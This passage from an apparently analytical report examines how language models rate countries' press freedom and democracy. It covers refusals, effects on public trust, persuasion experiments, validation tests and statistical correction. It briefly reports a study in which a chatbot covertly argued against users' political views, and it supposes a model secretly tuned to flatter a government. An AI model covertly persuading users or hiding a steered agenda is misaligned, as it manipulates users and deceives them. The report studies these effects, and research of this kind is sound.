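For example, if a model refuses 30 per cent of the questions about Corvenia's press and its answers to the rest average 40, the average across all the questions could be anywhere from 28 to 58. That range covers three of RSF's bands, from "very serious" to "problematic". Scoring each refusal as 50, as Loaiza and colleagues did with "No opinion", would give 43 and hide the uncertainty.

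Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to give a usable answer to about a third of the FavScore questions, and Grok 3 Beta failed on 68.5 per cent of those in Mandarin. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that these failures were split about evenly between democratic and authoritarian leaders, and concluded that leaving them out is unlikely to bias the results. The even split is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because a model could skip the most damaging questions about autocrats and the most flattering ones about democrats at the same rate. Some of the usable answers were also doubtful. In two thirds of a sample of Claude's Mandarin answers, Claude chose a number but hedged or declined to take a position in its rationale.

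How often a model refuses to answer depends heavily on the question. GPT-4o answered almost all of V-Dem's questions, so missing answers could hardly have affected its average. Where refusals are common, a researcher can compare V-Dem's expert scores for the questions the model refused with those for the questions it answered. If the experts rated the country lower on the refused questions, the model's average for that country is probably too high.

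## Experiments and surveys on people: whether AI answers change trust in the media and government

Loaiza and colleagues warn that models' ratings may cause distrust of already fragile democratic institutions. For that to happen, people have to ask a model about an institution and believe the answer. The answer then has to change their view of the institution, and the new view has to affect their trust in it or their behavior. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but mostly on topics other than country ratings.

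The steps multiply. Suppose that a share *e* of a country's adults see a press freedom rating that is *g* points off. They move their own estimate a fraction *w* of the way towards it, and each point of perceived press freedom changes trust by *k* percentage points. Compared with the effect of an accurate rating, average trust changes by

*e* × *w* × *g* × *k*.

For ChatGPT's press freedom ratings, *g* averages −16.8 if RSF's scores are correct. The other three quantities are much less certain, and the total is small if any one of them is close to zero.

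### How many people ask

About 10 per cent of people now use a chatbot for news every week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1 per cent call AI their main source of news. The figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Most of the growth was in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes that use did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. In the youngest age group, 17 per cent of people use chatbots for news, compared with 5 per cent in the oldest.

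A third of people who use chatbots for news, or about 3 per cent of everyone surveyed, ask them how reliable a news source is. This is one of the more common uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where few people trust the news. It is the closest use in the survey to asking for a rating, but judging one newspaper is a different task from judging a country's press, and the survey has no figure for how many people ask chatbots to judge a country's press.

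Politics also appears to be a minor subject in records of real conversations. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.30 million publicly released conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. The definition was broad enough to include help with a benefits form, and most requests were practical. These users had agreed to share their conversations or had used free public platforms, so they may not be typical. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite Anthropic's count for one week of September 2026, when about 5.75 per cent of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting.

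Even a tiny share of chatbot conversations can involve a lot of people. OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, according to Zu. If one in 100,000 asked how free some country's press was, that would be 180,000 questions a week. There is good evidence that people consult chatbots about news and politics, but nobody seems to have published how often they ask them to judge a country.

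### How accurate the answers are

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots' answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries checked answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists rated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

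The EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the AI assistants' answers. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* also gives the EBU's figures for serious sourcing problems (31 per cent) and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information (20 per cent). Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The EBU also reported some improvement since a BBC study earlier that year. There seems to have been no follow-up in 2026, and developers have since released newer models, so the current error rate could be quite different.

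These errors don't necessarily raise or lower trust. An answer that names last year's health minister as the current one is wrong, but it doesn't make the government look better or worse. If errors make an institution look better about as often as they make it look worse, their effects on people's opinion of it will partly cancel out. The effects will not cancel out if a model rates nearly every country's press too low, even when no single answer contains a false statement that a journalist could mark.

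The sourcing problems may matter more for trust in the media. If a chatbot attributes an invented claim to the BBC, a reader who discovers the mistake might blame the BBC. The published figures don't cover whether readers do this. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences, which could have made them strict.

### Whether people believe the answers

The results of two recent surveys appear to conflict on how much people trust chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 20 per cent of people trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37 per cent who trusted most news most of the time. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 63 per cent trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections, and 71 per cent for information about public services. Their respondents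 trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television, but less than experts and online search.

The wording probably explains part of the difference, since "at least somewhat" is a low threshold. Only 16 per cent trusted chatbots "very much" on elections. The samples also differ. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members probably use digital tools more than most people, and 93 per cent of their respondents had used a chatbot. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite, the figure for the British public was 58 per cent. This matters because, according to the Reuters Institute, 44 per cent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with only 17 per cent of non-users.

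The figure for users is the relevant one for estimating *w*, because people who never use a chatbot will rarely see its ratings. Using chatbots doesn't necessarily make people trust them, since people who already trust them are more likely to start using them.

General trust is also a rough guide to whether someone will accept a particular answer, especially a wrong one. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) tested this by showing participants a chatbot's verdict on whether a news headline was true and comparing the change in their trust with a control group's. Correct verdicts had medium to large effects. Incorrect verdicts, which called a false headline true or a true one false, had small to medium effects. This is the most direct evidence that people partly accept an AI system's mistaken judgement.

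People may give less weight to an AI's rating of their own country than to its verdict on an unfamiliar headline. Someone in Manila who reads several newspapers has their own evidence about the Philippine press, while someone in Oslo may have none and rely on the chatbot. If so, *w* is lowest for people's own institutions, which are the ones whose trust figures concern researchers.

Some users also check the original source. Across 27 markets, 4 per cent of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. Only 9 per cent of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4 per cent is nearly half of those users. People tend to overstate such habits in surveys, and a country rating may have no original article to click on.

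### How far a conversation moves opinions

The largest experiments on AI and political opinion measure deliberate persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with a model instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The average set-up moved opinions by 9.4 points relative to a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

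A person who asks how free the Turkish press is may read only one reply, so results for single messages are more relevant than results for long chats. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of 2.94 points, so the message must have moved opinions by about 7 points (2.94/0.41).

Models persuaded mainly by supplying information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, so a low rating with ten reasons would probably convince more people than a bare number, even if the reasons were wrong. When told to rely on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o became more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones. The two seem to have worked about equally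 well, so readers who can't tell them apart could still be misled.

Chatbots changed opinions of candidates less in the United States than in Canada and Poland. Before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump to 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, with about a third of it left after a month. The effect was still larger than that of the average political advertisement. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, as Scientific American reports, and opposition supporters there shifted by up to 10 points, according to an AFP report in The Star's *Studies* (2025).

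Researchers had recruited all of these participants for a conversation about politics. Velez and colleagues studied everyday use instead. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 US voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an unmodified version, and some of these also had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

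The open chat moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert arguing moved them by 0.034, a tenth as much and barely distinguishable from zero. The covert version had an opportunity to argue in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw basic income mentioned. After adjusting for this, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 on those who did receive an argument. The covert passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

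A question about press freedom falls somewhere between the two. The user has raised the subject and the whole reply is about it, but the model isn't trying to change anyone's mind, and the user may have wanted the answer for a school essay. The persuasion experiments are strong evidence that AI text can change political opinions, but they give a plausible range for *w* rather than an estimate, and the lower end of that range is close to zero.

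### From opinion to trust and action

Trust in an institution may be harder to change than an opinion about a policy. Only one experiment seems to have measured such trust directly. It concerned elections, and it found that AI-written text protected trust. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024), half of 4,293 registered US voters first read an AI-written article that drew on official guidance to warn them about a false rumour about the 2024 election, such as the claim that fraud changes results. The other half read one about office work. Both groups then read an article promoting the rumour.

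| Confidence that ballots nationwide will be counted accurately (0–10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read the warning first | 6.69 | 6.52 |
| Read about office work first | 6.62 | 6.25 |

Confidence fell in both groups, but it fell less in the group that received the warning. After adjusting for differences between participants, the benefit was 0.19 points on the ten-point scale, and it was no longer statistically significant a week later. The warning had a larger effect on belief in the rumour, about 0.5 points, which was still detectable after a week. A change in one specific belief therefore produced a smaller and shorter-lived change in general confidence. If country ratings work the same way, *k* is well below what a change in perceived press freedom would suggest.

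No published experiment seems to have shown people a distorted country rating and then measured their trust. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A low press freedom score is mainly a criticism of whoever interferes with journalists. Someone who learns that officials pressure editors might trust newspapers less because they print what officials want, trust the government less, or feel more sympathy for reporters. A study that measured only trust in "the media" would miss the other two reactions.

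Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could divide people in several countries into four groups and give each group either RSF's score, that score lowered by 17 points, that score raised by 17 points, or no score. They would then ask separately about press freedom, the news media and the government, both immediately and a month later. With about 2,150 people in each group, as Linegar and colleagues had, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 points on a ten-point scale if the answers were as precise as in that study. Researchers would have to tell participants RSF's actual score afterwards.

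There is better evidence that AI can affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. Across two studies with 14,779 people, the chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

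Changing people's attitudes and getting them to act were largely separate effects. The set-ups that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (correlations of 0.05 and 0.18). The studies compared only 15 and 8 set-ups, so a moderate correlation remains possible, but other results also suggest that the effects are separate. Attitudes moved mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A harsh rating could likewise change behaviour most among people who already distrusted the government, and a survey of average trust would hardly detect this.

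### The link between press freedom and media trust

Loaiza and colleagues support their concern about trust with a regression across countries. They compared RSF's press freedom scores with the share of people in each country who told the Reuters Institute that they trust most news most of the time. For 2024, the fitted line was

trust = 20.4 + 0.210 × press freedom score.

If *k* were 0.210, ChatGPT's average gap of 16.8 points would correspond to a drop of 3.5 percentage points in media trust (16.8 × 0.210), which is noticeable where only 37 per cent of people trust the news. There are several reasons not to read this as an estimate of harm.

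The relationship is weak and uncertain. The line's slope has a standard error of 0.104, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about zero to 0.42, and the 3.5 points could be anywhere from 0 to 7. Press freedom accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in trust between the 41 countries (*R*² = 0.089). Loaiza and colleagues had also removed four places because each had a large influence on the line.

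| Removed from the 2024 regression | Press freedom score | Trust predicted by the line | Actual trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 86.6 | 39% | 69% |
| Kenya | 53.2 | 32% | 64% |
| Nigeria | 51.0 | 31% | 61% |
| Hong Kong | 43.1 | 29% | 55% |

Three of the four combine low press freedom with high trust, the opposite of the pattern the regression is meant to show. Finland fits the pattern better. Removing influential points is a reasonable check, but these are real places, not data-entry errors. The paper does not report the 2024 slope with them included.

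A more basic problem is that the regression compares countries, not people who have seen different ratings. Denmark and the Philippines differ in wealth, education and political conflict as well as press freedom, and any of these could affect trust. Where press freedom does raise trust, it may be because free journalists produce better reporting, and a chatbot that rates Denmark 17 points too low does not change the quality of Danish newspapers.

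The calculation also assumes that everyone sees the rating and fully believes it. If 3 per cent of adults saw it, the share who ask chatbots about the reliability of news sources, and they moved halfway towards it, the formula would give

0.03 × 0.5 × (−16.8) × 0.210 = −0.05,

a twentieth of a percentage point. No survey of trust could detect that. For the people who did ask, the change would be 1.8 points, and the national figure would grow if more people used chatbots this way. All of this still relies on a value of *k* that nobody has shown to be causal.

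Finally, a rating that is too low can still raise the opinion of someone whose own estimate is even lower. In the invented country of Belmora, which experts score at 75 and a model at 58, suppose a resident thinks the press deserves 45 and moves 30 per cent of the way towards any rating. This person would end up at 48.9 after reading the model's answer and at 54 after reading the experts'. The model's answer leaves them 5.1 points lower than the experts' rating would have, but 3.9 points higher than before. Whether the chatbot has damaged trust therefore depends on whether the resident would otherwise have read a better source or none. Nobody has compared residents' own estimates with the models' ratings, so it isn't clear how common such cases are.

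### When lower trust is warranted

Losing trust in an institution is harmful only if the institution deserved that trust. Someone who stops believing a newspaper because its owner takes orders from a minister has learned something true. Errors in a model's ratings can therefore do harm by undermining trust in institutions that deserve it or by supporting trust in those that don't.

Undue pessimism is the more likely problem in free countries, because the models tend to rate press freedom low. A Norwegian who reads that editors often yield to government pressure may dismiss accurate reporting, including reporting on real abuses. Loaiza and colleagues write in one passage that people who overestimate press freedom may fail to notice attacks on the press, and in another that people who underestimate it may fail to notice them. Both are possible. The second could happen because people who believe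 the government already controls every newspaper have little reason to protest when it buys one.

Overly optimistic answers matter most in repressive countries, where models also tend to answer more favourably in the local language than in English. Such answers could make censored news seem independent and discourage people from looking for other sources. An equally large error would probably do less harm in Norway, where newspapers, courts and opposition parties would contradict it. In a country that has silenced its critics, a chatbot may be one of the few ways residents can learn about the censorship.

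Ordinary trust surveys can't separate these cases. According to the University of Oxford, trust in news fell in 29 of 48 markets in 2026, with some of the sharpest declines in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. Filipinos may have noticed that their press is under pressure and lowered their trust to match, or they may have lost faith in reporters who still do honest work despite that pressure. The national average would fall in either case.

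In Hong Kong, 55 per cent of people trusted most news in 2024, although RSF put the territory's press freedom in its "difficult" band. An accurate chatbot might lower that figure, and researchers who counted all lost trust as damage would then rate the chatbot as harmful. Some of the trust may be deserved, however, because outlets can report accurately even where press freedom is limited. To judge the chatbot's effect, researchers could ask participants how much they trust particular outlets, some with a good record of accuracy and some that repeat official claims. A useful answer from a chatbot would raise trust in the accurate outlets relative to the others, even if average trust fell.

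## What validation would have to show before a model's ratings are used

A model's ratings can correlate highly with an expert index and still contain most of the errors that researchers have found so far, so a high correlation isn't enough to justify using the ratings as measurements. The nine tests below would catch those errors, but no published study seems to have run all of them on a model.

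| Test | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Define the concept and each point on the scale | The model and the experts answer different questions |
| Use expert scores published after the model's training ended | The model repeats scores it has memorised |
| Report gaps in points as well as correlations | All scores are too low, too high or too close together |
| List the countries and regions with the largest errors | A good average hides very bad ratings |
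| Repeat with other wordings, answer orders, languages and model versions | The score depends on how or when someone asked |
| Test countries that changed recently | The answer is out of date |
| Count refusals as missing data | The average covers only the questions the model was willing to answer |
| Compare stated confidence with accuracy | The model is as confident when wrong as when right |
| Require sources that a person can check | The score rests on invented events, or on nothing |

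### What the tests involve

Validation should start with definitions, because a gap between two scores means little if they measure different things. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, tested how much definitions matter. Gara, an independent researcher, is building a dataset that places political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on sixteen scales from −10 to +10, such as commitment to liberal democracy. Gemini and Grok placed parties twice, first with only the names of the two ends of each scale and then with written definitions. The scores moved by 1.8 points on average, and 19 per cent moved by three or more. One model gave Israel's Likud +4 for liberal democracy when it treated elections as sufficient, and −3 once the definition specified that a party's conduct in power also counts.

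The definitions also reduced the average gap between the two models from 2.81 to 2.50 points. This is evidence of better reliability but not necessarily of better validity, since both models may have moved towards the examples in the definitions. For a country rating, the definition should at least specify which year the score covers, whether it describes law or practice, and whose conduct counts. Under the Political Terror Scale's rules, for example, Houthi arrests don't affect Yemen's score.

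To rule out memorised scores, researchers could collect a model's ratings shortly before an index comes out, archive them publicly and compare them with the experts' scores afterwards. This would work even for models with web search, because the new scores would not be online yet. Researchers could repeat the test with each new edition of the index, which would help because developers replace models often and a new model may have seen the scores used to test the old one.

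Before they see the results, researchers should decide how large an error they can accept. RSF's middle bands are 15 points wide, so a country in the centre of one changes band if the error exceeds 7.5 points. The average error can stay under that limit even when the errors for many countries are far above it. A model that was 3 points off in 150 countries and 27 points off in the other 30 would have an average error of 7. If most of those 30 countries were in sub-Saharan Africa, a researcher who studies that region would be better off without the model, but would learn this only from a list of errors by country.

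Repeating the ratings under other conditions roughly shows which differences between countries are too small to take seriously. If asking in Arabic instead of English moves a typical score by 8 points, a 5-point difference between Jordan and Morocco means very little. Model versions are harder to compare because companies change them with little notice. Gara found that some sessions had no record of which version was used.

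All five models that researchers have tested on V-Dem's individual questions did worse on codes that had recently changed. A good test of change includes many countries that stayed much the same as well as those that changed, so that it can count false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 180 countries changed substantially last year. A model that detected 8 of them but also flagged a tenth of the other 170 would flag 25 countries, 17 of them wrongly.

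Refusals need their own code in the data, separate from questions that don't apply and from answers at the middle of the scale. Gara leaves a score blank when a scale doesn't apply to a party, because a zero would put the party in the middle of a dispute it has no part in. Loaiza and colleagues score "No opinion" as 50, which similarly treats the lack of an opinion as a middle position.

Denney and DiGiuseppe check a model's confidence by measuring its calibration error. They group the model's answers by the probability it gave them, compare that probability with the share of answers that match the experts', and average the differences. A score of 0 means, for example, that answers given a probability of 80 per cent match the experts' 80 per cent of the time. On V-Dem's questions, GPT-6 Luna's average probability was 39 percentage points higher than its rate of agreement with the experts,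 so its calibration error must have been at least 0.39. For comparison, Denney and DiGiuseppe cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice knowledge test, where the error was 0.007 before the model was tuned into a chatbot and 0.074 afterwards.

Good calibration on one subject doesn't guarantee it on another, so researchers have to check it on country ratings. Some companies don't release the probabilities their models assign to answers, but researchers can ask the model to state its confidence instead. In several older models, stated confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right than how often the model repeated it.

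Sources have to exist, support the claim and be independent of the index, so a link to RSF's own country page doesn't count. Asking for sources may change the ratings considerably. When Claude re-scored 117 of Gara's placements from party platforms and other documents, the new scores differed from its recalled ones by 3.7 points on average and correlated with them at only 0.65. Switching to a different model changed the scores less, by about 2 points. This was a small pilot with one model, and it doesn't show which scores are better, since platforms record a party's promises rather than its actions. But it suggests that rating from memory and rating from documents need separate validation.

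### Correcting an average with a sample of expert ratings

A model whose ratings are consistently too low can still be useful if experts rate a random sample of the same countries. The sample gives an estimate of the model's average error, which researchers can then subtract. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea, which survey statisticians had long used, into a general method for machine-learning predictions. For an average, the formula is

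corrected mean = model's mean for all countries − average of (model's score − expert score) in the sample.

Suppose a model's press freedom scores for 180 countries average 48. Experts rate 30 of these countries, chosen at random, and their scores are on average 14 points higher than the model's. The corrected mean is 48 + 14 = 62.

The 30 countries might happen to be ones where the gap is unusually large or small, so the corrected mean has some uncertainty. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 9 points, its standard error is

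9/√30 ≈ 1.6,

which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 59 to 65. The original formula has a second term for cases where the model has rated only a sample of a larger population, but here it has rated every country. Because experts rated a sixth of all the countries, a standard adjustment for small populations lowers the standard error slightly, to 1.5.

The model saves expert time. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 18 points across countries. Without the model, the average of their 30 scores would have a standard error of 3.0 after the same adjustment. Experts would have to rate 80 countries to reduce it to 1.5.

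How much a model helps depends on how closely its scores follow the experts', and some models don't help. In Loaiza and colleagues' study, DeepSeek's category scores followed the experts' most closely and Falcon's least closely. If the overall scores behaved the same way, then compared with using no model, DeepSeek would reduce the standard error by about a third and Falcon would increase it by about 1 per cent. *PPI++* (2023) describes an improved version of the method that automatically chooses how much weight to give the model's scores.

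Researchers can also calculate in advance how many expert ratings they need. To get a standard error of 1 point in the example, experts would have to rate about 56 countries. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for more complicated cases and warns that researchers who treat a model's predictions as expert ratings will plan samples that are too small.

The correction works only if the sample is random. Experts are probably easier to recruit in free countries, and the average gap for a country that RSF scores at 90 is −22.5 points, according to the line that Loaiza and colleagues fitted. A team that sampled only such countries would add 22.5 points instead of 14 and publish a mean of 70.5.

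The researchers also must not have used the same expert scores to improve the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that doing so makes the errors look smaller than they are and the intervals too narrow. This could easily happen with a chatbot if a researcher rewrote the prompt until the model's ratings matched the experts' in the 30 sampled countries. The gap would then be small in those countries but might still be large in the other 150.

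Even with a perfect sample, the corrected mean is an estimate of what experts would have said about all 180 countries. If the experts are too pessimistic, it will have the same bias.

### Why the correction doesn't repair one country's score

In the example, the gap for the three invented countries averages 14 points, with a standard deviation of 9. Adding 14 points to every country's score before publishing the results would remove the average gap but leave errors in individual scores.

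| Country | Model | Model + 14 | Expert | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland | 66 | 80 | 89 | −9 |
| Belmora | 50 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Corvenia | 43 | 57 | 48 | +9 |

The average is now exactly right, at 67. But Arland has dropped from RSF's "good" band to "satisfactory", and Corvenia has risen from "difficult" to "problematic". Before the correction, the model had placed Corvenia in the right band.

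The standard error of 1.6 describes the average of 180 countries. For a single country, the relevant figure is the 9 points by which the model's error varies between countries. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of the corrected scores will be within 18 points of the experts' scores. A country with a corrected score of 62 could then have an expert score anywhere from 44 to 80, a range that covers three of RSF's bands. Having experts rate more countries would make the average more precise, but it would narrow this range only for the countries they rated.

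Adding the same number to every score also leaves the ranking unchanged, including its mistakes. Researchers could calculate a separate correction for each region, which would help if the model's errors differed mainly between regions. But with 30 expert ratings spread over six regions, each correction would be based on five countries and have a standard error of about 4 points.

A similar problem arises in regressions. Suppose a researcher uses the model's scores to study whether richer countries have freer media. If the model underrates rich countries most, the relationship will look weaker than it is, and adding 14 points to every country's score will not change that. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method can correct the slope by estimating, from the sampled countries, how the model's errors vary with income. But the method assumes that the ratings are the outcome of the regression. Researchers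 often use press freedom or democracy to explain something else, such as economic growth, and those regressions need a different correction.

### The model as a replacement, a rater or a research assistant

The cheapest design is to replace the experts with a model, as in the comparison by Weidmann and colleagues. It saves almost the whole cost of the index, but it would end the supply of new expert scores. Researchers would then have to test each new model version against increasingly old ratings, and they could no longer correct the average. Keeping a random sample of experts each year would avoid this but save less money. That design would be good enough to estimate a global trend but not to rank countries.

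Gara instead treats each model as one fallible rater in a panel. In June 2026, nine models from eight companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3, scored the parties separately, and the published score is the median of their ratings. Gara uses this approach because many parties in the region have never published a manifesto and the usual expert surveys hardly cover them.

The nine models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 or 0.87 depending on whether the calculation treats the steps of the scale as equal. Gara classifies 72 per cent of the scores as settled, 23 per cent as provisional and 5 per cent as contested, and publishes a range for the contested ones.

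Publishing a range matters for cases such as Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government and now runs the country. On a scale of opposition to or support for the regime, five models rated the group −9 or −10, and four rated it between +7 and +8. Both sets of models gave the same facts in their reasons, but their ratings differed because some took "the regime" to mean the old government and others the new one. The median rating is −9, which on its own would hide the second reading. A question about Niger's government in 2023, the year of the coup, is similarly ambiguous.

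Gara stresses that agreement between models is evidence of reliability and not of validity, because the models learned from overlapping text. Adding models also helps less than it seems to. If any two models' errors have a correlation of *c*, the average of *k* models is only as precise as the average of

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent raters. With nine models and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 1.6 raters, and even a hundred models would be worth only 1.7. Nobody knows the correlation for country ratings. Alpha can't reveal it, because separating the models' errors from real differences between countries takes a benchmark from outside the panel.

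Gara looked for shared bias by comparing models from the United States with models from China. On some scales, models from different countries disagreed more than models from the same country, by 0.29 points at most. This is weak evidence against a national bias, and it can't rule out a bias that all nine models share. The only human scores so far are Gara's own, and Gara also wrote the definitions that the models used. Independent human scoring is planned but has not taken place.

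High agreement can also hide clerical mistakes. In the first version of the paper, an import error attached 154 of GPT-5.5's 961 ratings to the wrong party codes. Correcting it in October 2026 raised alpha only from 0.86 to 0.87. Many of the misplaced ratings had gone to codes that matched no party, so there were probably few other ratings to compare them with.

An index such as V-Dem could add language models to its panels of about five experts per country. V-Dem's measurement model gives more weight to raters whose answers fit well with the others'. If nine language models made the same error, their answers would fit well with each other and could outweigh those of five experts who knew better. Entering one combined rating for all the language models would reduce this risk.

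In another design, the model gathers evidence and the experts still do the rating. V-Dem's experts currently give scores without recording the facts behind them, which makes it hard to find out why a country received a 2. Edgell, Lachapelle and Maerz, in *Achieving Transparency, Traceability, and Readability with Human-Coded Data*, discuss the wider problem of documenting such judgements. For V-Dem, Maerz and Weidmann propose in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)* that a model write background information with references for each country, year and question. Experts would then verify and rank this material, which is meant to make the scores more transparent without adding much to their work.

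Maerz and Weidmann outline a pilot on version 16 of V-Dem's data, covering influential questions whose answers depend on particular events. An OpenAI model with web access writes the background and suggests provisional codes, and the researchers compare the results with V-Dem's own codes. The pilot uses software that Maerz and Benoit present in *Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*. It prepares for an experiment during the coding of version 17. No results from either seem to be public yet.

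When the pilot's results appear, readers should check whether the model could have found V-Dem's published scores on the web, since that would make agreement easy. The version 17 experiment should not have this problem, because the experts will rate countries before V-Dem publishes the scores.

The greatest risk of this design comes from giving all of a country's experts the same summary. If the summary leaves out a crackdown that only local newspapers covered, several experts may miss the crackdown. Their answers would then agree more closely, and V-Dem's published uncertainty range would narrow even though the score had become less accurate. An experiment could measure this by giving some experts no summary, some a full summary and some a version that omits one important event. If experts with the incomplete version rated the country more favourably than those with no summary, they would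 be relying on the summary too much. The researchers would have to keep those ratings out of the published data.

For an established index, sourced background seems the most promising of these designs, even though it saves the least money. It keeps the experts' judgement and leaves a record that others can check. A panel of models makes more sense where no expert survey exists, as long as people rate at least a random sample of the cases.

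### How much proof each use needs

A wrong rating from a chatbot usually does little harm to a single student, but the same mistake can reach everyone who asks. Users can't run the tests, so testing is the developer's job. A reasonable minimum would be for the chatbot to quote a named index with its year and to mark anything beyond that as the model's own estimate. This is fairly easy to test because the correct figure is public. Someone who asks how democratic the United States is should get V-Dem's figure for 2025, not the much higher one for 2023.

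Researchers who publish a dataset should run all nine tests and release the prompts, model versions and every individual answer. They should also publish the uncertainty of each score. Gara includes the spread of the panel's ratings in the dataset for this purpose, and suggests that other researchers treat it as measurement error in their analyses. This is better than treating each score as exact, but it will understate the error if the models share a bias, because the spread measures only how much they disagree.

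Decisions about aid need more proof, because they often depend on a fixed threshold. Suppose a donor used the corrected model scores from the example, with their typical error of 9 points per country, and applied MCC's pass mark of 25. A country that experts would score at 35 would fail about 13 per cent of the time. If 20 countries were in that position, two or three would probably lose their eligibility by mistake. The risk would be below 1 per cent only for countries that experts would score at 46 or higher.

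Using a model for such decisions would also give governments a reason to influence it. V-Dem can protect its experts from pressure by keeping them anonymous, but anyone can publish text that a model may later learn from or find on the web. A donor should test how much a model's ratings change when someone adds flattering articles to its search results. Countries that receive failing ratings should be able to see the evidence and challenge it.

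Even an accurate country rating is the wrong kind of evidence for an asylum claim, because a country may deserve a high score overall and still persecute a small religious minority. Validation would have to show that a tool finds the information that bears on one person's claim. Testers could take past cases that depended on a particular passage in the government's country notes and count how often the tool left it out. The Home Office's evaluation of its search tool did not report such a check. Since a wrong refusal can send someone back to torture, even a low rate of omissions would be hard to accept unless officials also read the notes. Claimants and their lawyers should be able to see any AI summary that an official used.

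### Who should set the standard

Developers have an interest in choosing tests that their own models will pass, which is a reason to involve outsiders. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a role for itself in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement would apply the ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI systems. According to the FTC (2026), a company may be misleading its customers if it skews a system's answers in pursuit of an ideological goal and keeps that goal hidden. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and accepted public comments until 31 July. It does not seem to have issued a final version yet.

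According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC reasons that customers expect the most accurate answers the technology allows because companies advertise AI systems as tools for solving problems. A company that deliberately steers the answers towards another goal may therefore be deceiving its customers, whatever its motive. Mistakes alone don't count as deception. A company can avoid deceiving customers by disclosing the steering clearly and prominently, though a general disclaimer probably won't be enough.

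By this reasoning, ChatGPT's low press freedom ratings would not be deceptive, because there is no evidence that OpenAI intended them. A model might be deceptive if its developer had secretly tuned it to flatter a government. But the FTC seems more concerned with American politics. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the agency may object to companies training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against particular groups. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and cites Colorado's AI law as an example of a state pushing companies to alter their models' output.

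The proposal has little evidence behind it. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts these examples with the Oversight Board's data on refusals by real models.

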